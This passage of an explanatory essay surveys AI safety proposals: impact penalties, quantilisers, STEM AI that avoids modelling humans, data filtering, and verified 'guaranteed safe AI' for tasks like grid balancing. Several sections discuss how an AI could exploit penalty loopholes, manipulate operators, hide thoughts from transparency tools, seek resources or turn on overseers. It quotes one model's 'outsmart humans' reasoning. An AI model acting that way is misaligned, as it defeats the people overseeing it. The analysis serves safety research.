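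Sometimes a large effect is the purpose of the task. *Low impact* considers an AI that must paint every car pink. People will notice, and the AI shouldn't blind them to reduce its impact. Exempting all further consequences of the paint doesn't work, because the AI might use self-replicating nanomachines as paint. People would accept noticing the pink cars and reject the spread of nanomachines, but the impact penalty was supposed to avoid modelling that judgement. The article suggests that designers could approve a short list of consequences, or that the AI could report every large effect to its operators and let them decide. Either would still require much less than a complete account of human values.

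The list of approved consequences might be very short for two strawberries. Someone will see them and perhaps eat them. This is probably the easiest case for an impact measure, and the problem gets harder as the task becomes more useful. A cure for cancer changes populations, pensions and hospitals, and its users want most of those changes.

### A penalty that stops everything

Rohin Shah worries that a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would also prevent every useful action. Whether it would depends on how well the measure separates catastrophes from useful actions. The earlier example could also include a catastrophic plan that earns 1, the same as the short route, but shifts the other attainable values by 0.8. At a penalty weight of 5, this plan scores −3 and the long route scores 0.4, so the agent takes the long route and does no great harm.

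Now suppose the catastrophic plan exploits a gap in the measure, so that its apparent shift is only 0.05. It scores 1 − 0.05λ, which is higher than the long route's 0.9 − 0.1λ at every weight. The plan's score falls below zero only when λ exceeds 20, so the only safe weights in this example are those at which the agent does nothing.

Developers could start with a very high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. With the accurate measure, the first plan to score above zero is the long route, at a weight just below 9. With the faulty measure, it is the catastrophe, at a weight just below 20. The method protects well against a badly chosen weight but not against a loophole, and *Low impact* predicts that a capable AI will find loopholes because the penalty gives it a reason to look for them.

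Paralysis could still be useful as a warning. An agent that can't proceed without a large side effect could name the effect and ask a supervisor. Shah has argued elsewhere for making AI systems act slowly and reversibly, so that people can stop a plan they dislike. He thought this might remove about 95% of the problems. His opponent in that discussion replied that most of the risk might lie in the remaining 5%, and that "reversible" is another human concept that someone has to translate for the machine.

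Even an agent that always chooses inaction may not be harmless. One critic points out that there are many physically different ways of "doing nothing", which vary slightly in details such as when a display refreshes or how the circuits radiate. If every other action carries a huge penalty, the agent may use those differences to pursue its goal. Both this and copying a strawberry would require a far more capable system than any gridworld agent.

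### Limiting how hard the system tries

Another safeguard limits how hard the system pursues its goal, without changing the goal itself. Arbital calls this mild optimisation. An AI asked to paint one car pink would paint one car and stop, because it isn't trying very hard to get the highest possible score.

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser gives this idea a precise form. The designers choose a base distribution, a source of ordinary plans such as those a person might produce. The system ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the very best. No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

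expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and q is 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds even if the designers never thought of that kind of disaster, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden effects.

The guarantee weakens when ordinary plans almost never achieve the task. If only one human plan in 10¹² would copy a strawberry successfully, q has to be around 10⁻¹² for the system to succeed reliably. The bound then allows harmful plans to become a trillion times as likely, so it offers almost no protection. The base distribution is also usually a model of human behaviour, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out. Random plans would avoid this, but almost none would do anything useful.

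### Whether stopping requires a model of people

Some critics think "do nothing else" is a poor test of alignment. One argues that an AI that shared human values would fail it, because about 1.8 people die every second and such an AI would want to help. The same critic doubts that training can produce a very intelligent system that stops abruptly after one task. In the critic's example, the reasoning that led the system to breed one puppy would probably lead it to breed another. If this is right, the strawberry task may be harder than building an AI that people could safely use.

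Defenders see the narrowness as the advantage. They think developers under time pressure are more likely to succeed with a limited task than with specifying everything people value. They also expect an error in a strawberry-making AI that doesn't model its operators to be less terrible than an error in one trying to satisfy human values, for the reasons Kumar and Garrabrant gave about bugs.

Two commenters on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* disagreed about whether such an AI could work without a model of people. One saw little hope of specifying "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call a harm, and thought an AI would need similarly good predictions just to follow instructions. The other thought it more than 50% likely that a system with full knowledge of human values would be much harder to build than one that avoids unnecessary effects and reports large ones. The latter could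 make a burrito without predicting what people would think of how AI burrito-making affects society in the long term.

The second commenter's position seems stronger for a strawberry in a sealed room. People can choose the room, the default and the few objects that matter, and the AI doesn't need to know why. The first commenter's point is stronger when the AI has to work where people live, because it will keep coming across objects that nobody listed. It could ask about each one, but it would need some idea of what people care about to know which questions were worth asking.

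## STEM AI: a system trained only on science and mathematics

A machine that copies strawberries has little need to understand people. Yudkowsky has considered preventing an AI from learning to understand them, whatever its task. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes this idea. A genie, in Nick Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie may not model any mind in more detail than its designers have approved. For instance, they might let it treat people as moving objects that give orders, but not let it learn enough about them to manipulate them.

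The ban also covers modelling other AIs, distant civilisations and the system's own mind. The hope is that the AI would find it harder to manipulate its programmers, be less likely to simulate a person who could suffer, and have more trouble improving itself. It could still be extremely good with materials and machines. Arbital presents the ban as one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build without making it too weak to matter.

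The main drawback of a STEM AI is that it is hard to instruct. Someone who tells an assistant to clear a warehouse expects it to know that this means removing the boxes, not the shelves or the staff. The obvious way to give the system that understanding is to let it learn what its users want, but the ban on modelling humans rules this out. Users would have to describe each task in physical terms, and designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe task-performing AI, including getting it to accept correction.

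The ban is also hard to enforce. One design would have the AI monitor its own modelling and divert anything that might become a model of a mind. This would require a test for whether a computation amounts to a person, and the test must have no loopholes but still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work. The AI would also have to detect when it was modelling something that people partly affect, such as the load on a power grid or the antibiotic resistance of hospital bacteria. The other design uses only algorithms that engineers fully understand, and people approve each new subject that the AI may think about. If the AI proposed a new kind of human model every second, people would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

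A commenter on the article thought the idea could wait until researchers had run out of urgent things to think about. In the commenter's view, developers would accept such a large loss of ability only if they were unusually well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could control as long as it didn't think about them, and argued that something deeply wrong with such a system would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good objection to using a ban on modelling humans to patch a system already known to be faulty, but it is weaker if the ban is meant to help people find out whether the system is faulty.

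### Hubinger's four criteria

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version that developers could attempt with ordinary machine learning. They would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it was not thinking about anything outside this sandbox. This sandbox limits what the AI thinks about, unlike the transit planners' sandbox, which limited what the AI's output could affect.

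Hubinger judges each of his eleven proposals on four criteria. One is outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective. He thinks STEM AI is probably not outer aligned, because the best possible solver of science problems would have goals that conflict with those of humans. These goals might include getting more computers and avoiding interruptions.

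Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model with the intended objective. For STEM AI, the hope is instead that a model confined to its sandbox never develops the dangerous behaviour of the ideal solver. Hubinger points out that the sandbox isn't quite sufficient, because a model that reasons only about engineering could design another model that reasons about the outside world. Developers could try to rule out any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or they could make sure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it judges each output by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences. He expects both to be easier without human models, since a model that represents goal-directed creatures is more likely to become goal-directed itself.

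His other two criteria concern competition. A team with a reasonable lead must be able to train the system without losing that lead. In 2020 Hubinger thought this would depend on how well machine learning handled hard scientific problems compared with language. The finished system must also do the work people want advanced AI for. This is one of the biggest obstacles, since most jobs involve dealing with people. But he thinks that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than the output of any other kind of AI. They might also give their owners enough of an advantage to invest heavily in aligning more general systems.

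STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that could not help with alignment research, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans and alignment research is partly about humans. Hubinger worries that it could therefore make matters worse, for example by designing much faster computer chips, which would make advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be aligned. Developers might reduce the problem by directing the system towards technologies such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer), but Hubinger is unsure whether this would be possible or would help.

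### Telling physics from manipulation

Garrabrant defended the approach in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah in 2021. He claimed that developers may be able to build a system that does scientific work without modelling humans, that this may be safer, and that such a system may be enough to get the world through the dangers of advanced AI. He thought there was a small chance that all three claims were true, but that the possibility still deserved a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim.

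Garrabrant's main reason had changed since 2019. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that human modelling is very close to manipulation in the space of possible designs. By 2021 he had a clearer idea of what "close" should mean. He thought that people who looked inside a system would be unable to tell which of the two it was doing, and this worried him more than the chance that a system doing one would suddenly start doing the other.

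Suppose an AI writes up a bridge design for a group of engineers. If it is allowed to model its readers, it can work out which wording will make the weak points clear, or which wording will get the design approved. Both tasks use the same knowledge, and the computations may look similar. If the AI is forbidden to model readers, overseers only have to detect whether it is thinking about people. Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, but he saw no hope of separating honest thoughts about humans from manipulative ones.

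This argument doesn't depend on the audit of finished designs that concerned the transit planners. It asks overseers to enforce a ban on modelling people, rather than only on manipulating them, because they might be able to detect violations of the broader ban. That ban also forbids a great deal of harmless thinking. Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general.

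### Feedback on results and feedback on process

Shah began with the view that how much a system models humans depends mostly on its task, and much less on the source of its feedback. His example was iterated amplification, a training method in which a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the answers they produce together, and the cycle repeats. He thought developers could use it to train a very capable physics system that knew little about people.

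Garrabrant replied that the people in such a scheme also supervise how the system reasons, and that this supervision contains a lot of information about them even when the task does not. Shah restated this as the difference between feedback on results and feedback on process.

Suppose a system calculates how far a beam will bend. With feedback on results, its answer is compared with a measurement, so the correction comes from how the beam actually behaves. With feedback on process, an engineer reads the working and marks down assumptions she distrusts or steps she can't follow. After thousands of such marks, the system has learned what engineers distrust and what they can follow, and the engineers would rather it didn't have this knowledge about them.

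Formal proof is a partial exception, because Lean's kernel can check the steps of a finished proof without human judgment. But the kernel does not assess how the prover decided what to try, and no similar program exists for judging whether a physicist's approximation is sensible.

Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten while adding only 1% to that in a marketing system, though he stressed that he had made up the ten. The two increases could be the same size. If the physics system starts with 1 unit of information about people and the marketing system with 900, process feedback adds 9 units to each. The addition matters more for physics because that system had so little to begin with. Shah conceded that he had not appreciated this before the conversation.

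Without process feedback, however, nobody corrects the system's reasoning during training, so it has to discover its own method by trial and error. Garrabrant compared this to running an evolution. The overseers of the beam calculator would know that its answers matched the measurements, but not why. It might have learned sound mechanics, or a strange procedure that happens to match the measurements for the beams it has seen. It might also have acquired a goal of its own that good answers serve for now.

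Garrabrant regarded teaching the system about its judges and leaving its reasoning unsupervised as different kinds of risk, and he was not sure which was greater. He was not satisfied with either approach, so he argued that researchers should work on both. Shah still preferred to improve oversight.

### Shah's doubts

Shah would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people. AlphaFold showed that a system could do a particular task without learning from people, but people already demonstrate general reasoning, and a system can learn it from them far more easily than it can rediscover it. This resembles his earlier argument about bits, applied to methods of thinking instead of goals.

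He also agreed with a questioner that an AI unable to deal with people would be uncompetitive. Considering the whole plan, he estimated that amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

Shah's other doubt concerned systems far more capable than people. An AI has to predict its overseers to turn on them at the right moment, and he mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman system with no model of humans could not do this. But a much more powerful system with goals of its own may seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It would find people there and could learn about them very quickly. A system trained under human supervision might at least have learned to try to help people.

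Garrabrant did not want to rely forever on the system's ignorance of humans either. He expected to use the system for a particular purpose and then stop, and he accepted that this postpones the problem of making the future reflect human values. How good the plan is therefore depends a lot on what the system would do in the meantime. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whether or not anyone worked on removing human models.

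### Self-play from a pretrained base

*Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Most of the strongest scientific systems of 2025 and 2026 were trained on human text, roughly as Shah expected. AlphaFold is an exception, but the systems that now prove research theorems and write programs are mostly language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they are trained on mathematics or code.

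Self-play looks like a way to avoid training on human writing. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and Garrabrant hoped that something similar might work for mathematics and perhaps physics. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried it with computer programs in *Absolute Zero*. A single model invents tasks and then solves them. Each task starts from a program, an input and its output. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest, for example an input that would give a certain output. Running the program in Python shows whether the answer is right.

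The model also earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. It attempts each new task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the task earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is

1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest score to the hardest task that the model sometimes solves. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

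Training Qwen2.5-7B-Coder with this method raised its average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training used only programs. The trained model's combined average for mathematics and coding was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model of the same size, which was trained on 57,000 selected examples.

But the "zero" in the title refers only to the self-play stage. Every model in the experiment had already been pretrained on human text and code, and the gains depended heavily on what it learned from that.

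| Starting model | Average before self-play | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The experiment shows that a pretrained model can improve its reasoning without new human examples, but not that a model could learn to reason without pretraining. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules define both the game and the winner. A Python interpreter does nearly the same for programs, but no simulator does so for all of physics.

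It also gives a small example of unsupervised reasoning, since the solver's reward depended only on its final answer and format. The Llama model occasionally produced worrying trains of thought, including one about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and ask for further research. This is poor evidence that the model had an actual plan, but the idea of outsmarting humans most likely came from pretraining, because the self-play tasks were about programs.

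### Removing a field of knowledge

Developers could instead keep the human text and filter out whatever they don't want the model to know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, such as "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

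When they had to assess each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing material. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, but the effects of filtering withstood 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. A few hundred steps or fewer had usually been enough to undo earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training. It is evidently much harder to teach a model what it never learned than to recover knowledge it has only learned to suppress.

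This is less encouraging for a STEM AI than it first appears. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but doubt that it works for tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as writing abusive text. Other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic material had mixed results. Some knowledge of people is precise, like the findings of experimental psychology, but most of it is spread through everything people write, so a filter strict enough to remove it all would leave no human writing. Even in a physics textbook, the order of explanation shows what students find hard.

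A developer might therefore start with an empty dataset and add only safe material, such as equations, measurements and simulation output. One critic of STEM AI notes that even then, the format and range of the problems would reveal something about human technology and psychology. For example, exercises in decimal notation with tidy answers suggest something about the people who set them, though this would be of little help in manipulating people.

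The filtered models' ignorance also has limits. When the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, they used it well. A STEM AI that read its users' messages could learn about its users in the same way, although picking a fact out of a passage is far easier than working out someone's psychology from a few emails. The 10,000 steps are not a large obstacle either, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues hope that the scarcity of good data on weapons would hold attackers back, but data about people are plentiful, and a system that got access to the internet would find all it needed.

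They also left open how to decide what to exclude, and used an existing test of biological knowledge as their target. The developer of a STEM AI would have to decide how much knowledge of people counts as a human model, and then find a way to detect it.

### How anyone would know that the human model is missing

Asking the system questions about people is the obvious way to test what it knows about them, but the results can easily mislead. On the four-option biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had to discard items that other models could answer without reading the question. A test can also underestimate what a system knows. A system trained only on equations would fail any questionnaire in English, regardless of what it had worked out about its operators.

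Retraining the system might be a more informative test. If a little training on human material quickly produces a good model of people, the system probably had the knowledge already. Several researchers have argued that a system really does lack an ability if many such attempts fail to bring it out. But a very capable system might learn about people quickly even with no prior knowledge of them, so this test is least informative for the systems that worried Shah most.

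In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant compared the property he wanted to check with mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. He did not propose it as the actual measure, and an example shows why. Suppose half of all bridge designs are sound, and an engineer's yes-or-no verdict agrees with the laws of mechanics 90% of the time. Before anyone looks at the design, her verdict is worth 1 bit of uncertainty. A program that knows only mechanics predicts it with 90% accuracy, so the mutual information is

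1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The program shares half a bit with the engineer for each design, though it has no idea that she exists.

One participant suggested measuring only the information that remains once physics and other background facts about the universe are known. This correctly gives zero in the bridge example. But it may remove too much, because if a powerful system deduced how people behave from those background facts, the measure would also be zero, even though the system had an excellent model of humans. This may be why Garrabrant thought the right concept was something like "logical mutual information", which nobody has yet defined.

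Transparency tools, which would inspect the computation itself, might easily find thoughts about people and still miss the danger. A questioner pointed out that a system could reason about agents in general, conclude that some agent was probably running its sandbox, and attack that agent without knowing it was human. Garrabrant found general reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about humans, but still frightening, and he was unsure whether powerful systems could do without it. Shah would have forbidden general reasoning about agents too, which would exclude parts of economics and game theory and much of the mathematics closest to alignment.

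Any such check also creates pressure towards versions of the system whose thoughts about people the tools can't detect, similar to the pressure the transit planners faced when they debugged their system. This would become a serious worry if developers used the tools' output as a training reward, which would also make the check a form of process feedback.

### What the proposed uses leave to specify

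If all this succeeded, a developer would have a system that was brilliant at physics but knew nothing about people. The developer could ask it for stronger materials, better batteries or a design for a quantum computer, and write most of each request in physical terms. The system would be of little use in medicine, since it couldn't learn much about treating patients without data about them.

It is harder to see how such inventions would deal with the danger from other AI systems. One participant in the conversation thought that advanced technology must give its owner great influence, and gave the example of someone inventing nuclear weapons in 1800. Others replied that they could see no way to use such a weapon without enormous harm, and that whoever took control would still have to make AI safe afterwards. Another critic has complained that nobody has a plausible plan for using a STEM AI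 to stop somebody else from building an unrestricted AI a year later. A STEM AI could not even represent that goal, because it concerns what people do.

Brain scanning is the most developed suggestion. As a proof of concept, Garrabrant offered a version he called silly: turn Jupiter into a computer, invent the scanning technology, and run a huge tree of emulated people who consult one another to answer questions. He thought this would be a good deal safer than iterated amplification, which only approximates such a tree with a trained model.

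The scanner needs a specification. An optimiser told to extract as much information as possible from a piece of tissue could end up recording the random motion of warm molecules. A participant who proposed something similar excluded thermal noise. Somebody must still decide whether to record only the connections between neurons or also the chemical state of each connection. Engineers can state either choice in physical terms, but the right one is whichever makes the copy think as the person did, and checking that requires comparing the copy with the person. People could do this themselves, perhaps after trials on animals. They would also have to keep the scans away from the AI that designed the scanner, because a brain scan is about as detailed a source of information about a human as anyone could give it.

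The emulated people would also need instructions. An audience member asked what would happen if someone in the tree was asked a trivial question, such as whether he likes bananas, and thought he could do more good by answering a different one. Garrabrant and Shah replied that one should choose people who do as the user asks. One participant thought such a tree quite unlikely to preserve human values. Another thought a small tree probably would, but expected ideas that spread because they are catchy to take over a large one.

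The participant who worried about catchy ideas suggested dropping the tree and letting copies of AI safety researchers live in a virtual village for a hundred years while five minutes passed outside. The village would run about ten million times faster than the outside world, so nobody outside could follow the work as it happened. Someone would have to decide beforehand what the researchers should work on and whether they could leave.

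## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a proof

A ban on modelling humans is hard to enforce, because overseers would have to recognise models of humans inside the system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the AI has learned or how it was built. Even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands, a separate program has to show that the AI's output is safe before anyone acts on it.

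The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against both and produces a certificate, which may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues write the whole system as

⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩

Here π is the policy, the rule the AI uses to choose its actions, and m is the world model. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier V computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies only if the result lies in a permitted range.

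In Zave and Jackson's terms, m contains the domain assumptions W. The safety specification is closer to the requirement R than to S, because it describes outcomes in the world rather than the machine's behaviour. A proof that it holds therefore covers more than a proof about a sorting program, but depends much more on W. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that safety measures of this kind presuppose a model that contains the people affected, the options and the consequences. For example, if a model of a factory leaves out the night cleaner, no proof based on it can show that she is safe.

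Most world models also have to include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which lists what each person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe whichever of these things happens. This can require very little knowledge of people. For pedestrians, the modeller might specify only that nobody moves faster than 10 metres per second. But a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did within that limit could never pass a busy pavement at normal speed, because anyone at the kerb might leap in front of it. To let the car drive, the modeller has to rule out some movements, which means describing how pedestrians actually behave. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and requires models of the social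 and mental worlds as well as the physical one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing at levels 1 and 2. They want at least level 8, where the tester knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. Level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read. Writing proofs takes so much expert labour that they suggest training an AI to do it. It would learn only from mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, so it would be a small STEM AI.

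### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. This table lists their levels, and the last column adds whether each one needs a model of humans.

| Level | Specification | Where a human model comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nowhere in the specification |
| 1 | Judges rely on their general impressions | The AI can gain by predicting the judges |
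| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | The interpreter has to know what people mean |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | Usually nowhere |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for human concepts | Those networks |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | The AI that writes the parts |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for safety in general | The rules themselves contain a lot about people |
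| 7 | Everything people might want, in every situation | The specification is a complete human model |

Level 3 fits Kumar and Garrabrant's demand best. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Each is useful but covers only one narrow danger.

At level 4, a rule for a factory robot might be that its arm never moves while a person is within two metres. The logic is clear, but a neural network decides what counts as a person. If the network fails to recognise someone crouching under a tarpaulin, the robot can satisfy the formula and still hit them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law applies to such proxies. Partly for this reason, they require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which removes the pressure to keep raising a score.

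### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple has argued that safety in general means much less than everything people value. If it meant all of that, writing level 6 by hand would be hopeless. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, from December 2022, he proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). It holds that people can find a set of understandable features of the future such that keeping them all near zero is technically feasible and would very probably be enough for humanity to avoid an existential catastrophe. A ban on all change might prevent such a catastrophe, but it is certainly not feasible.

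*Safety First* quotes Dalrymple's plan to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, before anyone tries to specify value. The aim is to give people time to work on that harder problem with less at stake. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* expresses doubt that any finite set of rules would be enough.

Dalrymple's optimism rests largely on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries. A boundary can be defined as a Markov blanket, a layer of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once the state of the layer is known, the outside provides no further information about the inside. A cell's membrane is roughly such a layer, as are a person's skin and senses, and an organisation's doors, accounts and contracts play a similar role. The AI would have to respect these boundaries, a rule that *Boundaries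 for formalizing an MVP morality* presents as a minimal morality for early AI systems.

The rule doesn't mention preferences, and different learners might well find the same boundaries. Dalrymple accepts that the rule leaves a lot out. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that he thinks it could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary.

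D'Alessandro notes that the idea has much in common with a libertarian tradition in ethics, which philosophers have debated since Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s. He also recommends the literature on non-domination. A slave whose master never interferes with him is still not free. Similarly, an AI could acquire the power to cross everyone's boundaries and still comply with the rule as long as it didn't use that power.

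### Surgery and consent

A surgeon removing an inflamed appendix cuts the patient's skin, as an attacker with a knife would. A rule against breaking the skin would prevent the AI from performing surgery, which Dalrymple might accept, but it would also forbid vaccination, one of the main defences against pandemics.

Consent is the natural exception. Physically, it is a signal from inside the boundary, such as a signature. But a signature only counts if the patient understood the operation and was free to refuse, and an unconscious patient can't sign. Judging these cases requires a model of what the patient understands or would have said.

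The exception also gives the AI a reason to obtain signatures. If spoken words count as crossing the patient's boundary, the AI can't speak to her, but if they don't, the rule lets it talk her into anything. The rule would have to separate informing her from manipulating her, which is close to the distinction that Garrabrant saw no hope of drawing inside a system that models people.

Somebody also has to decide whose boundaries count, since an antibiotic destroys the boundaries of bacteria. If the AI must prevent deaths from violence, it may have to cross an attacker's boundary to protect the victim's. An AI could also buy up a town's food and let the residents starve without touching anyone.

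The hypothesis can hold despite the surgical case, because it is only about existential safety, and an AI that runs a water supply never has to perform surgery. Manipulation and starvation are more serious problems for the hypothesis, because either could be part of a catastrophe.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that handles surgery better. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default utility. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose death scores 0, survival with an injury from the surgeon's slip scores 0.5, and a normal recovery with a scar scores 0.9.

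If the default is 0, because the patient would have died without treatment, the slip does not count as harm. If it is 0.9, the slip counts as harm but the normal recovery doesn't. If it is 1, for perfect health, even the normal operation counts as harm if tablets would have cured the patient without a scar. The default therefore includes a standard of care, which people have to set. The utilities also depend on the patient, since a stiff finger matters more to a violinist. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

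### Balancing a power grid

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple founded. Nora Ammann's May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, lists balancing energy grids as one possible application. A much simplified grid with illustrative numbers shows how the three components would fit together.

Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Let x be the deviation from 50 hertz. Once a minute, a neural network makes a correction u, while changes in supply and demand shift the frequency by d. The world model for the deviation a minute later, x′, is

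x′ = x − u + d, with d anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1

The specification is that the deviation always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier needs to show only that, for every x in that range, the network removes at least half of the deviation without overshooting. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.35

A grid that starts within the limits therefore stays within them. People's behaviour is nondeterministic in the model, so they can switch on their kettles at any time, as long as d stays in its range.

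Such a neat argument may be impossible to find for a real grid. Ammann suggests training another neural network to act as a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose steady decrease shows that a system is settling down. The size of the deviation works as a Lyapunov function here, because it shrinks whenever it exceeds 0.2.

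Now suppose a power station fails and d is −0.4. If the deviation was already −0.3, it can reach −0.55, even though the network has behaved exactly as the verifier proved it would. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the world model still fits and switching to a trustworthy backup controller if it doesn't, because shutting down the controller without a backup could black out the grid.

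The specification also has a gap. Cutting off a town raises the frequency, so a controller could stay within the limits by disconnecting customers. The engineers could forbid this, but in an emergency they may have to disconnect somebody, and then they need an order of priority for hospitals, factories and homes. Ammann wants people affected by such choices to deliberate over which risks are acceptable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reported in 2025 that the agency was funding six teams to work on such questions.

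Her example specification sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. This has the same baseline problem as impact measures. A grid that nobody balances soon fails, so almost any controller would look safe by comparison. The existing control room's performance would be a better baseline.

Knowledge of humans thus enters through the range of d, which comes from records of demand, and through the order of disconnection. Neither would do much to help an AI manipulate its operators.

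### How much of the risk a proof covers

If a verified system causes harm, there are three possibilities: it violated the specification in a way that the model allowed for, the model was wrong, or the harm happened although the specification held. The total probability of harm can't exceed the sum of their probabilities:

P(harm) ≤ P(violation under the model) + P(model wrong) + P(harm although the specification holds)

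With illustrative values for the grid over a year, this gives

0.000001 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.060001

The proof covers only the first and smallest term, and a perfect proof would lower the limit to 0.06. Halving the last term, perhaps by adding the rule about disconnections, would lower it to about 0.035. The proof may still be well worth having, because if an unverified controller had a 20% chance of violating the specification, the limit without a proof would be 0.26.

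Even a figure of 0.01 requires a very accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. To keep the chance of a model error over the year to 1%, ε has to be about 2 in 100 million.

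*Epistemic Traps* (2026) criticises the framework because a policy can pass the verifier under a wrong world model and still be catastrophic. Optimisation can make this more likely. An AI searching for plans that score well under the model may favour those whose dangers the model misses, much as molecule generators may favour compounds that a classifier overrates. The model could then be much more likely to be wrong about the chosen plan than its average error rate suggests.

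### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million, started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple and his colleagues hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only under such guarantees, behind a "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of its machine-learning work, which would have paid a team to develop AI for the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved £18 million to the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to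 protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

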